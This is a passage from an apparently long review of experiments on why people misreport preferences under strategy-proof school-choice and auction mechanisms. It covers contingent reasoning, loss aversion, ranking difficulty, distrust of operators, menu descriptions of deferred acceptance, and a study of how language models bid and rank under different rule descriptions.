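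In a Danish survey that Che and colleagues cite, 20 percent of college applicants said they would change their list if they could get into any programme, and 60 percent of these had left out their favourite. Researchers who treat applicants' lists as their true preferences therefore tend to underestimate the appeal of selective colleges. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out that they can also overestimate how much families prefer nearby schools, because children often have priority at a local school and parents may leave out more competitive ones.

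Artemov and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions only about the colleges an applicant could have got into. In the example, the analyst would infer that the student prefers B to C and infer nothing about A. To compare the methods, they simulated a reform that changed which colleges applicants could get into. Their predictions were wrong for 40 percent of applicants when they assumed that everyone would submit the same lists as before, 25 percent when they estimated preferences by taking the lists literally, and 4.5 percent when they used the method they recommend.

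These figures come from simulated applicants who rarely make mistakes that worsen their placement, so the method may work less well where such mistakes are common. The theory behind it also doesn't cover systems that break ties by a lottery held after people apply, as New York's high schools do. Applicants there can seldom be sure that a school would reject them, so leaving it off their list is riskier.

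### Field trials with applicants

If applicants make errors because they underestimate their chances, better information might help. In Mexico City, students submit their lists before taking the exam that determines their priority. Bobba and Frisancho gave students from poorer neighbourhoods a mock exam and told some of them their results before they applied. About a fifth of students had underestimated how well they would do. Among these students, those who learned their results listed an 18 percent higher share of academic programmes than those who did not.

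Bobba and Frisancho concluded that the students had learned about their own ability and now wanted a more academic education. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted one all along, but had left out academic programmes because they expected to be rejected. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because students learned about both their ability and their chances of admission from the mock result.

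The on-screen alert in Israel came closer to warning applicants directly about a mistake. But every applicant who left out one version of a programme saw it, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many errors it prevented.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) describes a more recent trial in New York, in which researchers worked with the city's school system to email parents suggestions of particular high school programmes. The researchers could see which schools parents clicked on, and they invited about 2,200 applicants to a survey before the results came out. These suggestions may help families find schools they would otherwise overlook, but they don't address the belief that ranking a popular school first is risky.

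## Experiments that separate confusion from other causes

Suppose two parents submit the same list under deferred acceptance (DA), ranking a safe local school above their favorite. One thinks her child would lose the local place if the favorite school rejected the child. The other knows this is false but doesn't want his family to get its hopes up. A good explanation of DA would change only the first parent's list. The second parent isn't confused, and persuading him to submit a truthful list could make his family less happy.

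Admissions records seldom show why a parent misreported, so economists have designed experiments that remove one possible cause and measure how much misreporting remains.

### Mistaking one rule for another

Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to find out what an object is worth to someone. It works like a second-price auction against a random number. Suppose you own a voucher worth $5. You name the lowest price you would accept, and a computer draws a price between $0 and $10. If the draw is at least as high as your price, you sell for the amount drawn. Otherwise you keep the voucher. Naming $5 is a dominant strategy because the price you name affects only whether you sell, not the sale price.

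Suppose you wrongly think you will receive the price you name. Asking for $5 would then gain you nothing, and you would do best to ask for $7.50, which balances a high price against a good chance of selling. Under the real rule, asking for $7.50 means you miss every sale between $5 and $7.50, which costs you about 31 cents on average.

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) used the procedure to measure a value they already knew, and the measurement was wrong. They concluded that a sizeable share of participants had treated the task as a first-price auction. They warned economists not to assume that choices reveal preferences when the choices may be mistakes.

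The same misconception can't fully explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. It could produce a similar pattern, since a buyer who wrongly expected to pay her own bid would offer only $2.50 for the $5 voucher. A researcher would see sellers asking three times what buyers offered, even though nobody was attached to the voucher. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) found a strong endowment effect even among people who priced a known sum of money correctly and could calculate their payoffs.

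Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results and then tried closely related tasks. The pattern of misconception that fit the original task could not explain what people did in the new ones. People seem to misread the procedure, but saying that they mistake it for a first-price auction is probably too simple.

In school choice, the corresponding mistake is to treat DA as if it were the Boston mechanism. Everyday experience encourages this, because someone who pursues a long shot in job hunting or dating may lose the safer option in the meantime.

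### Knowing the rule but not working through the cases

People can also know a rule but fail to work out what it implies. *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) examines whether the difficulty comes from having several cases to consider or from not knowing which one is real.

Participants could buy a firm that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 points. Each participant named a price without knowing the firm's value. If the price was at least the value, she bought the firm at that price, and it was then worth one and a half times its value to her. In a version without uncertainty, there were two firms, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and the participant's offer went to both. The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version to make the average payoffs equal.

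| Price offered | Two firms, worth 20 and 120 | One firm, worth either 20 or 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gain 10 | Gain 20 or nothing |
| 120 | Lose 30 | Lose 180 or gain 120 |

Offering 20 is best in both versions, unless a person loves risk, and both require the same arithmetic to work this out. Participants played 20 rounds like this with varying values, then five in which the two values were so close that offering the higher one was best, all without feedback. Participants counted as successful if they offered the best price in each of the last ten rounds.

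Of the 183 people who faced two firms of known value, 41.5 percent succeeded, compared with 19.7 percent of the 188 who faced one firm of uncertain value. Among other participants, who faced one firm of known value, 62.6 percent succeeded. The success rate was therefore about 43 percentage points lower with one uncertain firm than with one known firm, and uncertainty itself accounted for roughly half of that gap. When Martínez-Marquina and colleagues repeated the comparison with people who had first practised on single firms, uncertainty accounted for about 40 percent of the difficulty.

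Risk preferences don't explain the gap. In the last five rounds, the higher price was best regardless of risk preference, yet 65 percent of participants with two certain firms chose it every time, compared with 48 percent of those with one uncertain firm. When participants wrote advice for a future player, 53 percent of those with two certain firms mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 27 percent of those with one uncertain firm. This difference statistically accounted for more than half of the gap in success. Uncertainty seems to stop people from listing the cases.

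This task is harder than bidding in a second-price auction in one way, because the best price depends on weighing gains against losses. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Esponda and Vespa that is closer to a strategy-proof mechanism. One option was better in one case, and the choice made no difference in any other. About three-quarters of participants chose well when they knew which case they were in. When the same people then chose without knowing, only about a fifth did.

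Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, apply this idea to several well-known errors, including overbidding in auctions. The sure-thing principle is that if you would choose the same option whether or not some event happens, you should also choose it when you don't know whether the event will happen. The paper compares the usual presentation of each problem with one that directs people to the cases where their choice matters. If a bidder values an object at 10 and is thinking of bidding 13, her choice matters when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 13. People chose differently under the two presentations, and this largely accounted for the errors. Someone who overbid only because she enjoyed winning would have little reason to change her choice.

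### Avoiding disappointment

Some people may misreport to avoid disappointment. In the theory of expectations-based loss aversion, a person compares what she gets with what she expected, and she feels a disappointment more strongly than a pleasant surprise of the same size. Her expectations depend on her choice, so she can protect herself by choosing an option that leads her to expect less.

Suppose a student values school A at 100 and school B at 60, and is sure of a place at B. If she ranks B first, she gets it and feels no surprise. If she ranks A first, she has a 10 percent chance of getting A and otherwise gets B, for an average value of 64.

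Her feelings about the result also count. She has a 10 percent chance of getting A, which she then compares with B, the outcome she had expected with a 90 percent chance. That pleasant surprise adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6 on average. Getting B after hoping for A brings a disappointment of the same average size, but if disappointments count three times as much for her, it subtracts 10.8. The total for ranking A first is then lower than 60, so she is better off ranking B first.

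| | B first | A first, 10% chance at A | A first, 80% chance at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the school | 60 | 64 | 92 |
| Pleasant surprise | 0 | +3.6 | +6.4 |
| Disappointment, counted three times | 0 | −10.8 | −19.2 |
| Total | 60 | 56.8 | 79.2 |

If she had an 80 percent chance at A, she would rank it first. The theory therefore predicts that people will demote long shots, as they do in admissions data.

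The general condition for two schools is short. Let *a* be the chance that only A is open to her, *b* the chance that only B is, and *c* the chance that both are. Let *d* be the difference in value between the schools, and *L* the weight she gives to disappointments minus the weight she gives to pleasant surprises, which is 2 in the example. Ranking A first raises the average value of her school by *cd*. It also raises the emotional cost by *Lcd*(*b* − *a*). She should rank B first when the cost is larger than the benefit, which means when

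*L*(*b* − *a*) > 1.

This cannot hold if *L* is 1 or less, or if A is at least as likely as B to be the only school open to her.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices*, argue that misreporting may be partly intentional because of loss aversion. They reanalysed data from serial dictatorship experiments and found that adding loss aversion improved their model's fit. The degree of loss aversion was in line with what explains ordinary caution about risk. Meisner and von Wangenheim, in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022), extend the theory to school choice and prove that a false list can be best for a loss-averse student only if it has a particular structure. They also show that students who are more loss averse or less confident than their peers end up with worse schools. As a result,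 DA can produce justified envy even when every student submits the list that is best for them.

A better fit doesn't show that loss aversion causes misreporting, because someone who mistakes DA for the Boston mechanism will also lower the rank of options she is unlikely to get, and will do so more often as her chances get worse.

In 2021, economists ran an online experiment with 421 people, mostly students at RWTH Aachen University, to separate the two explanations. Each participant ranked two jobs, one paying €10 and the other €4. The instructions gave the chances that only the €10 job was open, only the €4 job, or both. Participants got whichever open job they had ranked higher. There were no rivals or priorities, and nobody could end up without a job, so even someone who mistook the procedure for the Boston mechanism had no reason to rank the €4 job first.

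| | Only the €10 job open | Only the €4 job open | Both open | Loss aversion predicts a misreport if | Misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced chances | 40% | 50% | 10% | *L* is above 10 | 8 of 209 (3.8%) |
| Lopsided chances | 5% | 85% | 10% | *L* is above 1.25 | 16 of 212 (7.5%) |

Almost nobody is thought to have an *L* above 10, so the misreports with balanced chances are probably ordinary errors. The difference of 3.7 percentage points between the two groups is an estimate of the effect of disappointment. It is only marginally significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts is about −1 to 8 points. In earlier experiments with strategy-proof mechanisms, misreporting rates mostly ranged from 14 to 75 percent. The experimenters had decided beforehand to count disappointment as a major cause only if its effect was at least about 14 points.

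They describe 3.7 points as an approximate upper limit for any matching mechanism, because the lopsided chances give loss-averse people almost the strongest possible reason to misreport. Part of the 3.7 points may even come from a different motive, such as liking a job more because one ranked it first.

That limit may be too low for real school choice. For a participant with an *L* of 2, the benefit of misreporting was equivalent to only 36 cents, and someone with so little at stake may simply rank the larger payment first. The task also took only about six minutes, which left little time to build up hopes. A family that waits months for a letter about a child's school may feel disappointment much more strongly. Still, the result suggests that loss aversion does not explain most of the misreporting in laboratories, where the stakes are similarly low and the waits similarly short.

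The Aachen design also removed some other motives for misreporting. Some people don't want to be turned down, because it hurts their pride. Others may like a school better when it gives them high priority, as if the school had chosen them. These are preferences too, and explaining the mechanism would not change them.

### Trouble stating a preference

To report truthfully, people must also be able to write down their own preferences correctly. This was easy in most of the laboratory experiments, because participants received a list of payments and only had to copy it in order. Real applicants may have to compare dozens of programmes that differ in several ways.

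In *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2026) recreated this problem with 810 students at Wuhan University. Each market had 27 programmes, one for every combination of three universities, three fields of study and three tuition levels. Participants received a formula for scoring programmes and an on-screen calculator, but had to work out the ranking themselves. In the simplest formulas, the university mattered so much that the field and tuition only broke ties. In others, all three attributes had similar weight, and in the most complicated, the importance of tuition also depended on the university.

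Most participants took part in a serial dictatorship ordered by exam marks, and earned more the higher the programme they got stood in their true ranking. Some submitted a full list of 27 programmes. Others ranked only the universities, fields and tuition levels, and a computer built the full list, either by always putting the university first or by using weights the participant supplied. Another group took turns choosing from the remaining programmes. A final group did not compete for programmes, and earned more the closer their list was to their true ranking.

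The table shows how often participants got the best programme still available when their turn came. For the group that did not compete for anything, it shows how often their lists would have got them that programme in a simulated serial dictatorship.

| | University dominates | All attributes count | Attributes interact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, paid for accuracy only | 92% | 68% | 70% | 77% |
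| Full list, serial dictatorship | 64% | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| Attributes ranked and weighted | 58% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Attributes ranked, university first | 65% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Choosing in turn | 92% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

People who had nothing to gain from strategy still failed 23 percent of the time, so ranking is hard in itself. People who submitted the same kind of list in a serial dictatorship failed 44 percent of the time. By this measure, the difficulty of ranking caused slightly over half of their failures, and something about taking part in a mechanism caused the rest.

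Hakimov and Khanna attribute the rest mainly to misperceived incentives, though they note it could include loss aversion and similar motives. Effort might also play a part. The accuracy group earned money for every part of the list. But a student in the serial dictatorship who knew her mark could guess that much of her list would never matter, so she may have taken less care over all of it.

The shorter forms did not help. Even when the university dominated, so that the university-first form suited participants' preferences, they did no better with it than with a full list. With the other formulas they did much worse, partly because they could not express what they wanted on the form. For example, a student who would accept a less prestigious university to avoid tuition fees cannot say so on a form that puts every programme at her favourite university above every programme elsewhere, so her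 list will be false however well she understands the mechanism. This matters in China, where 23 of 31 provinces make applicants rank universities first and then the subjects within each.

When preferences were complicated, participants who chose in turn did better than even the accuracy group. The likely reason is that finding one best programme takes less work than ranking 27. Obvious strategy-proofness can't explain the advantage, because the accuracy group had no reason to strategise.

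The exact rates depend on an artificial task. Participants had eight minutes to rank programmes with an unfamiliar formula, whereas real applicants have weeks and can ask for help. But real applicants have no formula or calculator for weighing lower fees against a better university.

### Doubting the operator

A person can understand that reporting truthfully is best under the published rule and still doubt that the operator will follow it. This distrust is a different problem from confusion, and explaining the rule more clearly doesn't solve it.

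A simple auction shows how distrust should affect a bid. You value an object at 10, and your only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. You suspect that, with probability *t*, the seller will charge you your own bid instead of your rival's. If you bid *x*, you win with probability *x*/10, and your rival's bid is then *x*/2 on average. Your expected gain is

(*x*/10) × [10 − (1 − *t*)*x*/2 − *tx*],

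which is highest when *x* = 10/(1 + *t*). If you trust the seller completely, you should bid 10. If you think there is one chance in four of cheating, you should bid 8, and if you are certain of it, you should bid 5, as in a first-price auction.

Distrust of this kind therefore lowers bids, but most of the errors in the Houston auctions were overbids. The seller credibility experiment described earlier also suggests that distrust is at most part of the explanation, because most bids were untruthful even when the seller had to follow the rules.

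In school choice, distrust is harder to tell apart from confusion. A parent who suspects that officials quietly favour children who ranked their school first will submit the same list as a parent who has mistaken DA for the Boston mechanism. Researchers could distinguish them by asking both which list would be best if a computer followed the published rule exactly. The suspicious parent would say the truthful one. Asking people why they misreported, as in the Israeli telephone survey, is less reliable, because people who misunderstand a rule often don't realise that they do.

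Comparing sealed-bid and clock auctions doesn't separate confusion from distrust either, because a clock auction both protects bidders from a dishonest auctioneer and removes the need for contingent reasoning. Bidders who distrust the operator need evidence that it follows the rule, such as a good record or a way for outsiders to check the results.

### Which misreports each cause can explain

Failures of contingent reasoning best explain overbidding in second-price auctions. People who mistook the auction for a first-price one would bid too low, as would people who distrusted the seller. Those two causes fit the low bids that people often make in their first few rounds. In laboratories, mistaking the auction type is the more likely cause, because low bids tend to disappear with practice even though participants have no new reason to trust the experimenter.

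Nearly every account could explain why people put a safe school first under DA. The Aachen result suggests that disappointment explains only a small part of this behaviour in laboratories, which leaves mistaken ideas about the rule as the main candidate. Difficulty in ranking explains little there, because participants could see what each school paid. It probably matters more in national college admissions, where applicants must compare many programmes, but it would cause errors in all directions, rather than mainly leading applicants to rank competitive programmes too low.

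Even when none of these causes applies, someone may leave out a school because she is sure it will reject her. Telling her only that reporting truthfully is safe would give her no reason to change her list. She would have to learn that her chances are better than she thought, or that adding the school has no downside.

The Hungarian applicants who failed to ask for free tuition are harder to classify. They made more errors when free places became scarce, as loss aversion predicts, but richer applicants also made more errors, which the simple version of the theory doesn't predict. In that version, the difference in value, *d*, drops out of the condition for misreporting, so it shouldn't matter how much a family needs the money. A fixed dislike of being turned down would fit better, since a family that needs the money less has less reason to risk rejection. If richer families instead put less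 effort into seeking a free place they are unlikely to get, reminding them what free tuition is worth might help more than explaining how DA works.

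## Experiments that change how the mechanism is described

An explanation of deferred acceptance (DA) can teach people how the computer works out the assignment, that no other list beats a truthful one, and why this is so. People can learn one of these without the others. Ann, the student in the earlier example, could trace every application and rejection that leads her to school Y and still suspect that a cleverer list would have got her into X.

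In theory, Ann could use the procedure to check that a truthful list never gets her a worse school than another list would. With three students and three schools, she has 6 possible lists, and Ben and Cal can submit 36 combinations of lists, so she would have to run DA for 216 cases. Hardly anyone would do this, which is why she needs either a proof or a description that makes the proof very short.

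The experiments below varied what participants learned about a mechanism without advising them what to report. They therefore measure what people can work out from an explanation rather than whether they follow advice.

### A vote and an auction

In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, an earlier version of their paper on menus, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) tested menu descriptions on two mechanisms much simpler than DA. They had 200 American adults, recruited online, play ten rounds of a voting game and then ten rounds of a second-price auction. The computer chose the other votes and bids at random.

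In the voting game, three people each vote for a number from 1 to 5, and the middle vote wins. Each person has a favourite number and earns less the further the winner is from it. Voting for your favourite is a dominant strategy. For example, if your favourite is 2 and the others vote for 3 and 5, then 3 wins whether you vote for 2 or 1. You might still vote for 1 to pull the result down, because that would help if the rule took the average of the three votes.

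Half the participants read the usual description, in which the computer sorts the votes and picks the middle one. The other half read a menu description, in which the "obtainable numbers" are the other two people's votes and everything between them, and the obtainable number closest to your own vote wins. In the example, the obtainable numbers are 3, 4 and 5. You can't change that range, and voting for 2 gets you 3, the number in it that you like best.

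In the five-bidder auction, the economists again randomly assigned participants to the two descriptions. Under the usual description, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under the menu description, the highest rival bid is your "price to win", and if you bid more than that, you get the object at that price.

| | Vote, usual description | Vote, menu description | Auction, usual description | Auction, menu description |
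|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful choices | 70% | 80% | 37% | 34% |
| People truthful in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% | 13% | 10% |
| Average earnings | $2.83 | $3.00 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

In the vote, the menu description cut untruthful choices by a third and doubled the number of people who were truthful every time. The increase in earnings was small enough to be due to chance. The menu description made no difference in the auction. The rates of truthful bidding in the auction look low partly because a bid counted as truthful only if it was within 10 cents of the bidder's value.

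The menu description of the vote was harder to follow. Before voting, participants answered questions about how the rule worked. Under the usual description, 88 of 100 answered every question correctly on the first attempt, compared with 68 of 100 under the menu description.

| Description of the vote | Truthful choices, people with no mistakes on the questions | Truthful choices, people with some mistakes |
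|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 67% |
| Menu | 87% | 65% |

People who understood the usual description at once voted truthfully about as often as people who did not. Under the menu description, those who understood it at once voted truthfully much more often than those who did not. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that working out the result may help people see that voting truthfully is safe, but only when the description is built around the menu. If careful people simply did well at everything, the link between understanding and truthful voting should have appeared under both descriptions.

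However, only 12 people made mistakes under the usual description, so the experiment could easily have missed a link there. The gap between the two rows (22 points against 3) has a standard error of about 11 points, so there is a fair chance that there is no real difference. The menu questions were also harder, so the 68 people who got them all right may have been a more able group than the 88 who made no mistakes under the usual description.

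Eleven people given the menu description quit before voting, compared with 5 given the other description. If the most confused people quit, the menu group's average is too high. Someone voting at random has a one-in-five chance of picking their favourite. If everyone who quit had voted that way, the truthful rates would be about 74 percent with the menu description and 68 percent with the other, reducing the menu description's advantage from 10 points to about 6.

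### Why the auction description didn't help

Gonczarowski and colleagues offer the untested explanation that the two auction descriptions were nearly the same. The menu version of the auction mostly reverses the order of two sentences, while the menu version of the vote replaces sorting three numbers with a different calculation.

On the comprehension questions, some participants wrote their own bid as the price they would pay, as if they were in a first-price auction. The economists had hoped that the menu description would prevent this mistake, but it may have made it more common. Eighteen people made the mistake under the menu description, compared with 8 under the usual one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

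Even a bidder who fully understood the text might bid too high. The phrase "price to win" emphasizes that someone else's bid sets the price, which is the source of the illusion Kagel and Levin describe. The menu description gives the bidder enough information to recognize the illusion, but she has to work out for herself when a higher bid would change the outcome.

### Five descriptions of deferred acceptance

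The 2022 paper ended by suggesting that the organiser could tell people that a menu exists, that other people's reports determine it, and that they will get their highest-ranked item on it, without explaining how to calculate it. Gonczarowski and Heffetz, with Guy Ishai and Clayton Thomas, tested this on DA in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024). Each of their 542 participants received one of five descriptions.

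The traditional description explained the usual rounds of applications and rejections. The full menu description explained how to find a participant's menu by running DA without her and with the schools making the offers, as set out earlier. The short menu description left out that calculation. The fourth description was modelled on textbook definitions of strategy-proofness, which state that no other report can get a participant a better result, whatever the other participants do. The fifth gave almost no information and served as a baseline.

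Participants trained on their description, played ten rounds for money, and then took a test of whether they understood strategy-proofness. Training for the two full descriptions included calculating outcomes with an on-screen tool.

The experiment has to test knowledge of the procedure separately from knowledge of the incentive. In the example with Ann, suppose she submitted X, Y, Z and got Y. "Which school rejects Ann in the first round?" tests knowledge of the procedure. "Could Ann have got X with a different list?" tests knowledge of the incentive, and someone who knows that DA is strategy-proof can answer no without calculating anything. It also helps to ask "Could a different list have left Ann with Z?", because someone who has concluded that lists don't matter will wrongly answer no.

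| Description | Explains how to calculate the result | Explains the incentive | Average score on strategy-proofness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | No | No | 54% |
| Traditional | Yes | No | 56% |
| Full menu | Yes | Yes, through the menu | Similar to traditional |
| Textbook definition | No | Yes, as a general statement | 62% |
| Short menu | No | Yes, through the menu | 71% |

Under the traditional description, 76 percent of participants calculated the DA outcome correctly at the first attempt, but their average score on strategy-proofness was only 2 points higher than that of people who had learned almost nothing about DA. This is the best evidence that most confusion about DA is not about its steps. It also helps explain why passing a quiz on the procedure did so little to increase truthful ranking in the school-choice experiments.

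People scored 54 percent with almost no information, so the scores are easier to interpret as a share of the gap between 54 and 100 percent. The traditional description closed 4 percent of that gap, the textbook definition 17 percent and the short menu description 37 percent. The menu description was only a few sentences long and participants had practised with it, but most of the gap remained.

The textbook definition and the short menu description are logically equivalent by Hammond's theorem. The menu version still scored 9 points higher, probably because it shows why no other list would do better. Its reader learns that her list can't change what is available and serves only to choose from it, whereas a reader of the textbook definition has to take the conclusion on trust. The two texts also differ in how abstract they are, which may account for some of the 9 points.

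More surprisingly, the full menu description did no better than the traditional one, even though it contains the same second step as the short version. Gonczarowski and colleagues report in the latest version of their theory paper that the full menu description was harder to understand than the traditional one, though many participants could still calculate results with it. Perhaps participants focused on the calculation because they had practised it, and paid little attention to the sentence that mattered.

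Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest giving people the full menu description together with a short summary of the part that makes truthful reporting safe, but their experiment did not test this combination. It would at least avoid the main weakness of the short version, which does not explain where the menu comes from. A family told only that "your list cannot affect which schools are available to you" cannot check this or find out why a particular school was unavailable.

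The full menu description also makes it hard to see that no seat goes to two people, and Gonczarowski and colleagues note that this could affect how much some participants trust it. The description doesn't help a person who accepts the logic of the menu but doubts that the organiser really calculates one.

### Understanding and truthful play

The descriptions changed people's understanding much more than their behavior. Truthful play ranged only from 48 to 59 percent across the five groups.

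Chance could account for part of this small range. An average of about 108 people saw each description. If truthful play varied from person to person about as much as it did in the voting game, the highest and lowest of five groups this size would typically differ by 7 points even if the descriptions had no effect. Gonczarowski and Heffetz describe the average effects on behaviour as small.

But people who scored above about 75 to 80 percent on the test ranked truthfully at very high rates, much more often than people who scored lower. It seems that partial understanding helps little, and that people start to rank truthfully once they really understand the point.

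This would reconcile the large effect on understanding with the small effect on behaviour, because the same rise in the average score can take several people over the threshold or none. Suppose ten people each score 54 percent. A description that raises every score to 71 percent increases the average by 17 points, but nobody reaches the threshold, so nobody behaves differently. A description that raises four people's scores to about 97 percent and leaves the other six unchanged increases the average by the same amount, but takes four people over the threshold.

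However, the jump is a correlation across people, and the economists had not preregistered this analysis. A threshold's exact position is less reliable when researchers find it by looking at the data than when they predict it. High scorers might also rank truthfully for other reasons. People who read carefully and enjoy logical problems may be more likely both to score high and to rank truthfully, in which case coaching someone else to a score of 80 percent might not make her rank truthfully.

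How participants ranked could also have affected their test answers, because they took the test after the ten rounds. Those who had ranked truthfully throughout, perhaps without much thought, may have noticed that it never hurt them, while participants who had spent the rounds trying to gain by misreporting may have been reluctant to agree that it was pointless.

The random assignment of descriptions is better evidence on cause and effect, because it did not depend on how careful or able people were. Raising the average score by 17 points did not raise truthful play by more than about 11 points, and possibly by much less. A stronger test of the threshold would use a description that takes most people past 80 percent. If the threshold is real, nearly all of those people should then rank truthfully, including those who would have scored poorly with an ordinary explanation.

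Truthful play is also a poor measure of understanding. Guillen and Veszteg estimated that about half of the people who ranked truthfully under ordinary DA were following a default. A good explanation can't make these people more truthful, although it may keep them truthful if they later hear how popular a school is. Some people who understand DA well may still misreport because they dislike rejection or see no point in listing a school they can't get into. The test of understanding is informative because behaviour alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

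### A two-step description of top trading cycles

Katuščák and Kittsteiner had more success changing behaviour. Participants in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* applied for positions under top trading cycles (TTC). People who read the two-step menu description ranked truthfully more often, and the improvement was larger among those who were better with numbers.

Finding the menu by running ordinary TTC repeatedly is clumsy, but participants have to learn only one procedure. To follow the full menu description of DA, they have to imagine schools applying to students in a market that doesn't include them, and this difference may have mattered. Gonczarowski and colleagues also point out that Katuščák and Kittsteiner combined their full description with a short summary, so their participants got both the calculation and the reason. Participants in the DA experiment got either a full description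 or a short one.

There may have been more room for improvement under TTC, since people were less truthful under it than under DA in some, but not all, earlier experiments. TTC is usually described in terms of pointing and trading priorities, which can prompt people to think about what they have to offer and how best to use it. A description that hides the trading might therefore help more under TTC than under DA.

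An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning people to DA or TTC, with a full menu description, a short one or both. Until someone runs it, the success with TTC is a good reason to combine a procedure with a summary, but only weak evidence that this would help as much under DA.

The result on numeracy is consistent with the voting game, where the menu description helped the people who understood it quickly and made little difference to the others. This complicates the argument that strategy-proof mechanisms level the playing field. If a new description mainly helps people who follow arguments well, average truthfulness can rise while the gap between families widens. Nobody in the voting game was clearly worse off in absolute terms, but school places are scarce, and a family that stops misreporting sometimes takes a seat from one that still misreports.

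In the Aachen experiment on disappointment, at least 92 percent ranked truthfully, which suggests how well people can do when they only have to think about the menu. The experiment used Katuščák and Kittsteiner's framing but left out the calculation of the menu. The short menu description of DA also left out that calculation, yet truthful play stayed below 60 percent. Much of the difficulty in DA may therefore come from features that the Aachen task lacked and that people still see however the rule is described, such as a low priority at a popular school.

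### Descriptions for language models

People can now delegate bids and applications to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, so it is useful to know whether the same descriptions help these models. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four models play second-price auctions with three bidders and DA with four students and four schools. The model wrote a short plan before each decision. The researchers kept the values, preferences and rules the same and changed either the format or the accompanying text.

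On average, all four models bid below their values in sealed-bid auctions, whereas most people in the laboratory bid above theirs. An ascending clock brought the models' bids closer to their values, even though it did not show when rivals dropped out.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average bid minus value, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
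| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, but the clock also removed most of the very large errors, where a model bid $10 to $20 away from its value.

Zhu and colleagues then kept the same format and added text. One addition, which they call a payoff tree, laid out the possible outcomes for the model case by case. Another briefly explained why telling the truth is safe: in the auction, your bid determines whether you win but doesn't affect the price you pay, and in DA, a rejection just sends your application to your next choice. Other additions prompted the model to reason more itself, by tracing DA through its rounds or by considering what the other participants might do or believe.

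| Added text | Choices | Written plans in auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | Errors roughly halved in auctions and DA | No matching gain in stated understanding |
| Statement of why truth is safe | Better in auctions and DA | No matching gain in stated understanding |
| Prompt to consider the worst case of each bid | No detectable improvement overall | Changed |
| Prompts to plan ahead or think about others | Worse overall | Changed in some cases |

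With the safety statement, the average error in DA rankings fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. Error here is the share of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so swapping two neighbours counts as an error of about 17 percent. One such swap in every four lists would give an average error of 4.2 percent, and one in about every eighty lists would give 0.2 percent.

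The safety statement for auctions conveys much the same fact as the "price to win" that had failed to help people. It may have helped the models because they bid too low, whereas people tend to overbid. A bidder who shades her bid behaves as though she will have to pay what she bids, so learning that she won't removes her reason to bid low. A person who overbids typically knows this already, so telling her may not change her bid. An organiser would therefore need to know which mistake people are making before choosing what to explain.

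It is less clear why more reasoning should do harm. A participant in a strategy-proof mechanism doesn't need to predict what the others will do, but a prompt to think about them may suggest that she does. Tracing the rounds of DA carries a similar risk because it draws attention to rejections without showing that they are harmless. People in the 2024 experiment could likewise learn the procedure and miss its point. The payoff tree and the safety statement gave the models the conclusion, so they didn't have to work it out themselves.

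The best description improved people's understanding of DA much more than their behaviour, whereas good descriptions of auctions improved the models' behaviour and left their stated understanding about the same. The models' plans were only a few dozen words long, and the researchers scored them for particular signs of strategic understanding, so a model could have used the new information without writing it down. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations can't replace a direct check of the decisions. A designer who picked the text that produced the most sophisticated plans could easily have picked one that did not improve the bids.

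The researchers also tried an obviously strategy-proof version of DA, which was possible because they had chosen school priorities without cycles. In this version, each student in turn said whether a given school was their favourite among those left. The recorded rankings contained no errors, but this is weak evidence that students answered truthfully, because a student who answers yes to the first question leaves a ranking of only one school, which can't be in the wrong order even if the answer was false. Measuring errors in this format requires checking each answer against the student's true preferences.

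The four main models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in September 2026. The researchers chose them because they could follow the tasks but still made enough mistakes to study. They also tested more capable models, which were already so close to truthful play that the descriptions could improve it very little. For people who delegate a bid or a school list today, choosing a strong model probably matters more than how the organiser words the rules. They still have to tell the model what they want, and none of these descriptions would reveal a mistake in those instructions.

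## Experiments that tell participants what to do

An organiser can tell people to submit a truthful ranking without explaining why it is safe. People who trust this advice don't need to understand a proof. But people who accept advice they can't check may accept bad advice just as readily, so it matters why they follow it as well as how often.

### Advice from an unnamed source

Guillen and Hing (2013), in *Lying through Their Teeth*, tested advice on 109 students at the University of Sydney. Each student used top trading cycles (TTC) once, competing against three computer players for places at four schools. Each school had one seat, and the schools paid $20, $15, $10 and $5. The student had priority at her local school, which paid $15. Everyone first read a description of TTC and tried to solve a practice assignment.

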